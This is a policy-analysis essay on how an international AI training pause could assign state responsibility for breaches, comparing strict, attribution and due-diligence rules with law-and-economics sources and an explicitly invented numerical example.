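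## Strict or fault-based rules: incentives and mistaken blame

In most of the cases so far, the home state's government did not want the breach. A strict rule holds it responsible anyway, which gives governments a strong reason to police their companies but also blames them for runs they would have stopped if they had known. The attribution and due-diligence rules depend on fault, so a careful government is not held responsible. But they also give a government that wants a forbidden model an incentive to leave the training to a company and say that it knew nothing.

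### Care and activity

There is a similar choice in domestic accident law. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) analyzes its economics using the example of drivers and pedestrians. A driver pays for every accident under strict liability, but only if he was careless under negligence, which resembles the due-diligence rule.

Drivers choose how carefully to drive and also how far. Let x be the driver's care, y the miles driven, a(x, y) the driver's benefit after the trouble of taking care, and l(x) the expected harm to pedestrians per mile. Society is best off when this is as large as possible:

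a(x, y) − y · l(x)

A strictly liable driver pays y · l(x), so the choice that is best for him is also best for society. Under negligence, a driver who takes the required care pays nothing and picks the mileage that makes a(x, y) largest. He ignores the accidents that happen despite his care, so he drives too much.

In a pause, care would mean inspections and reporting rules, and mileage would be something like the number of laboratories a government allows to work near the limit. Suppose good inspections leave each laboratory with a 2 percent chance of a breach in a year. The yearly chance of at least one breach is then about 18 percent with ten laboratories and about 33 percent with twenty. Under a due-diligence rule, A answers for none of these breaches, so the rule gives it no reason to prefer ten laboratories to twenty.

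Shavell adds that the same happens with anything the standard of care leaves out, such as a firm's research into safety technology. If "reasonable steps" in a pause means inspections with today's tools, a government gains little by inventing better ways to monitor chips.

Shavell also thinks his analysis helps explain why courts apply strict liability to extremely dangerous activities, which are easy to single out and impose a real risk on people going about their ordinary lives. Frontier training is easy to single out, but B is not necessarily a bystander, since it may have sold the chips or hosted the published weights. When both sides' activity affects the harm, Shavell proves that no liability rule leads both to choose well, because that would require each to bear the whole loss. Lawyers usually compromise by excusing the injurer if the victim was careless. In a pause, that would excuse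 A if B had licensed the chips without asking who would use them.

### When a state should pay for its citizens

Posner and Sykes (2007), in *An Economic Analysis of State and Individual Responsibility Under International Law*, compare a state with an employer that pays for its employees' accidents, since in both cases people who did nothing wrong bear the cost. Posner and Sykes think holding the state liable is worthwhile only if it can monitor the culprits at reasonable cost and victims cannot get an adequate remedy from the culprits directly. Both conditions are probably met when a company trains a forbidden model in A. Victims in B may lack an adequate remedy because B's courts may not reach the company and its assets may be small beside the harm.

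They use the *Zafiro*, an American supply ship whose crew looted property in the Philippines, as an example of easy monitoring. States do not normally answer for what sailors do on shore leave, but here the officers let the crew ashore knowing that the local police had left, and a tribunal held the United States responsible. A ministry that let a company lease 36,000 chips, knowing that the company wanted to exceed the limit, would be in much the same position.

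Posner and Sykes find the argument about activity less convincing. A company that has to pay for accidents raises its prices, so its customers buy less. Most government services have no price, and politics may lead to too much or too little of an activity whatever the liability rule. Their view seems mostly right for a pause, since governments welcome laboratories for jobs and defence and would rarely turn one away over a small risk of blame. The case for strict rules then rests on better policing, and it is weak where policing cannot work, as with strangers who download a published model.

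Liability can even discourage an employer from monitoring its staff, because monitoring creates records that a victim can use against the employer in court. One remedy is to make the employer liable only if it failed to set and enforce a policy against the conduct. This is close to a due-diligence rule with a list of required steps.

### Two governments with no court above them

Nobody can measure the harm from a breach of a pause in money. Posner and Sykes think a state should ideally pay for the harm it does to others and no more, partly so that it can break a treaty when it gains more than the others lose. That may suit a tariff agreement, but few supporters of an AI pause would accept it. They also concede that actual sanctions match the harm only loosely, because states mostly impose remedies themselves. In a pause, the obvious remedy is for B to start training again, whether A's company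 went slightly over the limit or ten times over. If B joined because it feared the models, resuming training also makes B less safe.

The judge may also be biased. Shavell assumes for simplicity that courts can tell whether a driver took care. In a pause, B may be judging A, and B may want to find a breach because its own laboratories are impatient to resume work. Or it may want to find no breach, as the United States did when it needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda.

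Companies could also exploit a strict rule. A careless driver gains nothing when his employer has to pay for the accident, but a laboratory that wants to resume training would gain if its breach ended the pause. If B may suspend the pause after any breach, one determined company in either country can end it.

Posner and Sykes also ask who inside the state will respond to the penalty. Voters care about many other things, though industries that sanctions would hurt have reason to lobby for compliance. Authoritarian governments may police their officials better than democracies when their leaders want to. But nobody above the leader can prevent a breach he wants, and a strict rule will not restrain a leader who would be glad to see the pause end.

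Neighbouring ethnic groups can keep the peace without a common court. Some ignore offences by each other's members because each group expects the other to find and punish its own culprits. Others keep the peace because they fear that any quarrel will spread to both groups. *Collective Responsibility* (2014) quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who wrote in 1983 that collective responsibility "may be efficient in the conditions of primitive society". A strict rule that ends the pause after any breach relies on fear of a wider quarrel. It works only if breaches are rare, because each one that still happens sets the two sides against each other.

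### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two states have paused for five years. In each state, there is a 20 percent chance each year that a company breaches the pause without any government involvement, and the other state has an 80 percent chance of detecting such a breach. Investigators then decide whether the government was behind it, and they are right 70 percent of the time, whether or not it was.

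Under a strict rule, the state takes the blame for every private breach that the other side detects. The chance of this in one state in one year is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the chance of avoiding it is 0.84. Two states over five years make ten state-years, so the chance that neither state takes the blame for a private breach in that time is 0.84¹⁰, or about 17 percent.

Under the attribution rule, the state takes the blame only if investigators wrongly decide that it was involved. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.048 a year, so the chance that the state goes ten years without being wrongly blamed is 0.952¹⁰, or about 0.61.

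The attribution rule does worse when a government is behind a breach. The chance that the government is blamed is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, instead of 0.8 under a strict rule. If the government gains G from the breach, the penalty needed to deter it must exceed G ÷ 0.8 = 1.25G under a strict rule and G ÷ 0.56 = 1.79G under the attribution rule. Posner and Sykes accept raising damages like this when culprits sometimes escape, but think it is rarely necessary for states because most of their violations are easy to detect. A government working through a company is harder to catch, and B cannot easily make suspending a pause 43 percent more painful.

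Now suppose a strict rule leads governments to police better for fear of blame, and private breaches fall from 0.2 to 0.05 a year. The yearly chance of blame falls to 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so the chance of ten years without blame is 0.96¹⁰, or about 0.66, slightly better than under the attribution rule.

| Rule | Private breaches per state each year | Yearly chance that a state takes the blame for one | Chance that neither state does in five years | Chance of blame for a government-backed breach |
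|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, policing unchanged | 0.2 | 0.16 | 17% | 0.8 |
| Attribution | 0.2 | 0.048 | 61% | 0.56 |
| Strict, better policing | 0.05 | 0.04 | 66% | 0.8 |
| Due diligence, same better policing | 0.05 | 0.012 | 89% | 0.56 |

The result depends on the assumption that the strict rule cuts private breaches from 0.2 to 0.05 a year. If they fell only to 0.06, the strict rule would just match the attribution rule, because 0.06 × 0.8 = 0.048. The strict rule must therefore prevent more than 70 percent of private breaches to do better. That threshold equals the investigators' accuracy, because the detection rate affects both rules equally and cancels out. If investigators were right 90 percent of the time, the threshold would be 90 percent.

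A cut of that size may be possible at home, where a government can register and inspect every large cluster. It is much less likely for runs on rented chips abroad. AI may also make investigators more or less accurate. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that AI could help investigators digest complex evidence about cyberattacks, but could also let an attacker imitate someone else's style.

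The last row of the table assumes that a due-diligence rule improves policing just as much, and that investigators judge a government's care correctly 70 percent of the time. In Shavell's model, people take the required care under negligence because it protects them from paying, but he assumes accurate courts. A government that expects to be blamed for 30 percent of detected breaches even when it has been careful has less reason to spend money on care, so 89 percent is optimistic.

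The example also treats each year as independent of the last, although a company that gets away with a breach will probably encourage others. And it counts cases of blame, which need not end the pause if B has milder responses.

### Who has to prove what

An accuser normally has to prove its case, and the example suggests a good reason for that. Suppose each state has 0.02 government-backed breaches a year, a tenth of the private rate. Investigators correctly blame the government for 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014 breaches a year and wrongly blame it for 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Only 0.014 out of 0.074, or about 19 percent, of their findings against a government are true. If private breaches fell to 0.05 a year, about 48 percent would be true. Private breaches therefore make it easier for a guilty government to deny responsibility, and policing them also makes accusations more reliable.

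Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study a defender who receives an unreliable signal about which of several rivals attacked and wants to retaliate only against the guilty one. They show that deterrence can weaken if the defender detects more attacks that are hard to attribute, or if it insists on too much certainty. The defender does better if it can commit to a retaliation policy in advance, though it should not always commit to retaliating harder after every signal. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, they warn that answering every cyberattack risks punishing the wrong party and starting a much larger conflict.

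Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, studies a related trade-off for a coalition that jointly owns its deterrent and must choose a voting rule for retaliation. He compares voting rules by how well they separate real attacks from false alarms. Burdens of proof can be compared the same way, since shifting the burden mostly trades one kind of mistake for the other.

Suppose that if B must prove its case clearly, investigators blame the government for 40 percent of the detected breaches it backed and 10 percent of the detected private ones. If A must prove its innocence, they blame it for 90 percent and 60 percent. At the original rate of private breaches, the chance that neither state is blamed for a private breach over five years is 85 percent under the first standard and 36 percent under the second. But the second standard raises the chance that a government-backed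 breach leads to blame from 32 percent to 72 percent.

The best argument for putting the burden of proof on A is that A has the records. Bosnia lost much of its case partly because it never saw Serbia's complete records. But A would have to prove that nobody in its government ordered the run. To do that, it would need to disclose a great deal of official correspondence, and it might refuse for reasons unrelated to the run.

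A can more easily prove what it did after learning of the run. Baker and colleagues mention that members could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a real violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

### A presumption that the state can rebut

A middle course is to presume that A answers for any breach by its companies or on its territory, unless it does three things by fixed deadlines. The deadlines here are only examples.

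- It reports the run to the other members within 72 hours of learning about it, from whatever source.
- It stops the run within a week and seals every copy of the weights. If the chips are abroad, it cuts off the parent company's payments and staff.
- It opens the company's records, including its dealings with officials, to inspectors within 30 days.

If A misses a deadline, it is responsible, as it would be under a strict rule. If A meets every deadline, B can hold it responsible only with clear evidence that A's government was behind the run.

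This changes what a government does when it finds a breach that nobody else has noticed. Under a strict rule, it is blamed with probability 0.8 if it keeps quiet and with certainty if it reports, so it keeps quiet. Under the presumption, using the clear-evidence figures, the probability is still 0.8 if it keeps quiet but 0.1 if it reports honestly. A careful government can now defend itself with the inspection records that might have incriminated it under a strict rule.

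If both governments report every private breach, B learns of all of them, and each state's yearly chance of being mistakenly blamed is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The chance that neither is mistakenly blamed in five years is then 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent, even if policing does not improve. This result depends on investigators keeping to the higher standard of proof after a report.

While the deadlines run, B needs options other than resuming training. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses to ambiguous findings. B could ask for clarification, then investigate the particular site or staff, then ask for more intrusive access. In an extreme case, it could demand that A switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the inquiry. This would show that no breach was continuing on the declared clusters, but it could cost A a lot of money. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties,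 to deter a state from combining several ambiguous breaches into one large one.

The presumption works badly for very fast breaches. A run in Abu Dhabi that passes the limit in 31 hours may finish before A learns of it, and nobody can seal weights that are already on the internet. In those cases, A's defence would still depend on the controls it already had. Short deadlines would also be hard for governments with slow offices to meet. Services Australia needed five days to find and confirm OpenAI's report, though it had no reason to hide anything.

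### A staged breach

A state could abuse the presumption. Suppose A's ministry wants the results of a large run and orally asks a friendly company to carry it out. Near the end, the ministry pretends to discover the run, reports it, stops it and opens records that show no trace of the request. A has then met every condition of the presumption. If B must provide clear evidence, A is held responsible with probability 0.4, half the risk it would have faced if it had hidden the run.

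This is why a successful rebuttal should not close the case. If it did, staging a breach would carry no risk. Even with the case open, A may find staging one worthwhile, depending on what it keeps. Once inspectors have sealed the weights, A no longer has the model, but its engineers still know which methods worked.

Negotiators could reduce that gain by allowing B an inspected run of the same size. Staging a breach would then give A no lead. But this is a poor remedy if B fears the models themselves, because there would be two runs of the forbidden size instead of one.

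The timing of the report is some evidence of whether the ministry is honest. An honest ministry might find a run at any stage, whereas a dishonest one has reason to wait until the company has learned what it needs. The pause rules could therefore deny a state the rebuttal if the run has passed, say, one and a half times the limit when the state reports it. For the company training at home, that happens on day 44, about two weeks after the run crosses the limit. With the 36,000 chips in the Malaysian example, it happens on the sixth day, so an honest government would often report too late.

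Limiting how often a state can use the rebuttal would also help, but only if private breaches are rare. If each state has a 20 percent chance of one private breach a year, an honest state has about a 26 percent chance of two or more in five years. If the yearly chance is 5 percent, that falls to about 2 percent. A rule that allowed one rebuttal every five years would therefore wrongly blame many honest governments at the higher rate, but very few at the lower one.

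The Khan affair is the closest real-world test. Pakistan blamed its own scientist, A. Q. Khan, for selling nuclear technology abroad, then pardoned him and did not release his confession. Under the presumption, Pakistan would have had to open the laboratory's records or be held responsible for the sales.

Pakistan might well have refused even if Khan had acted alone, because the same laboratory enriched uranium for the country's own bombs. A government whose leading AI company also works for its defence ministry would have a similar reason to refuse. Baker and colleagues propose widening access gradually, starting with the accused state's most relevant employees and letting foreign inspectors in only if doubts remain. That protects military secrets fairly well, but in a staged breach those first employees might be the people who arranged it.
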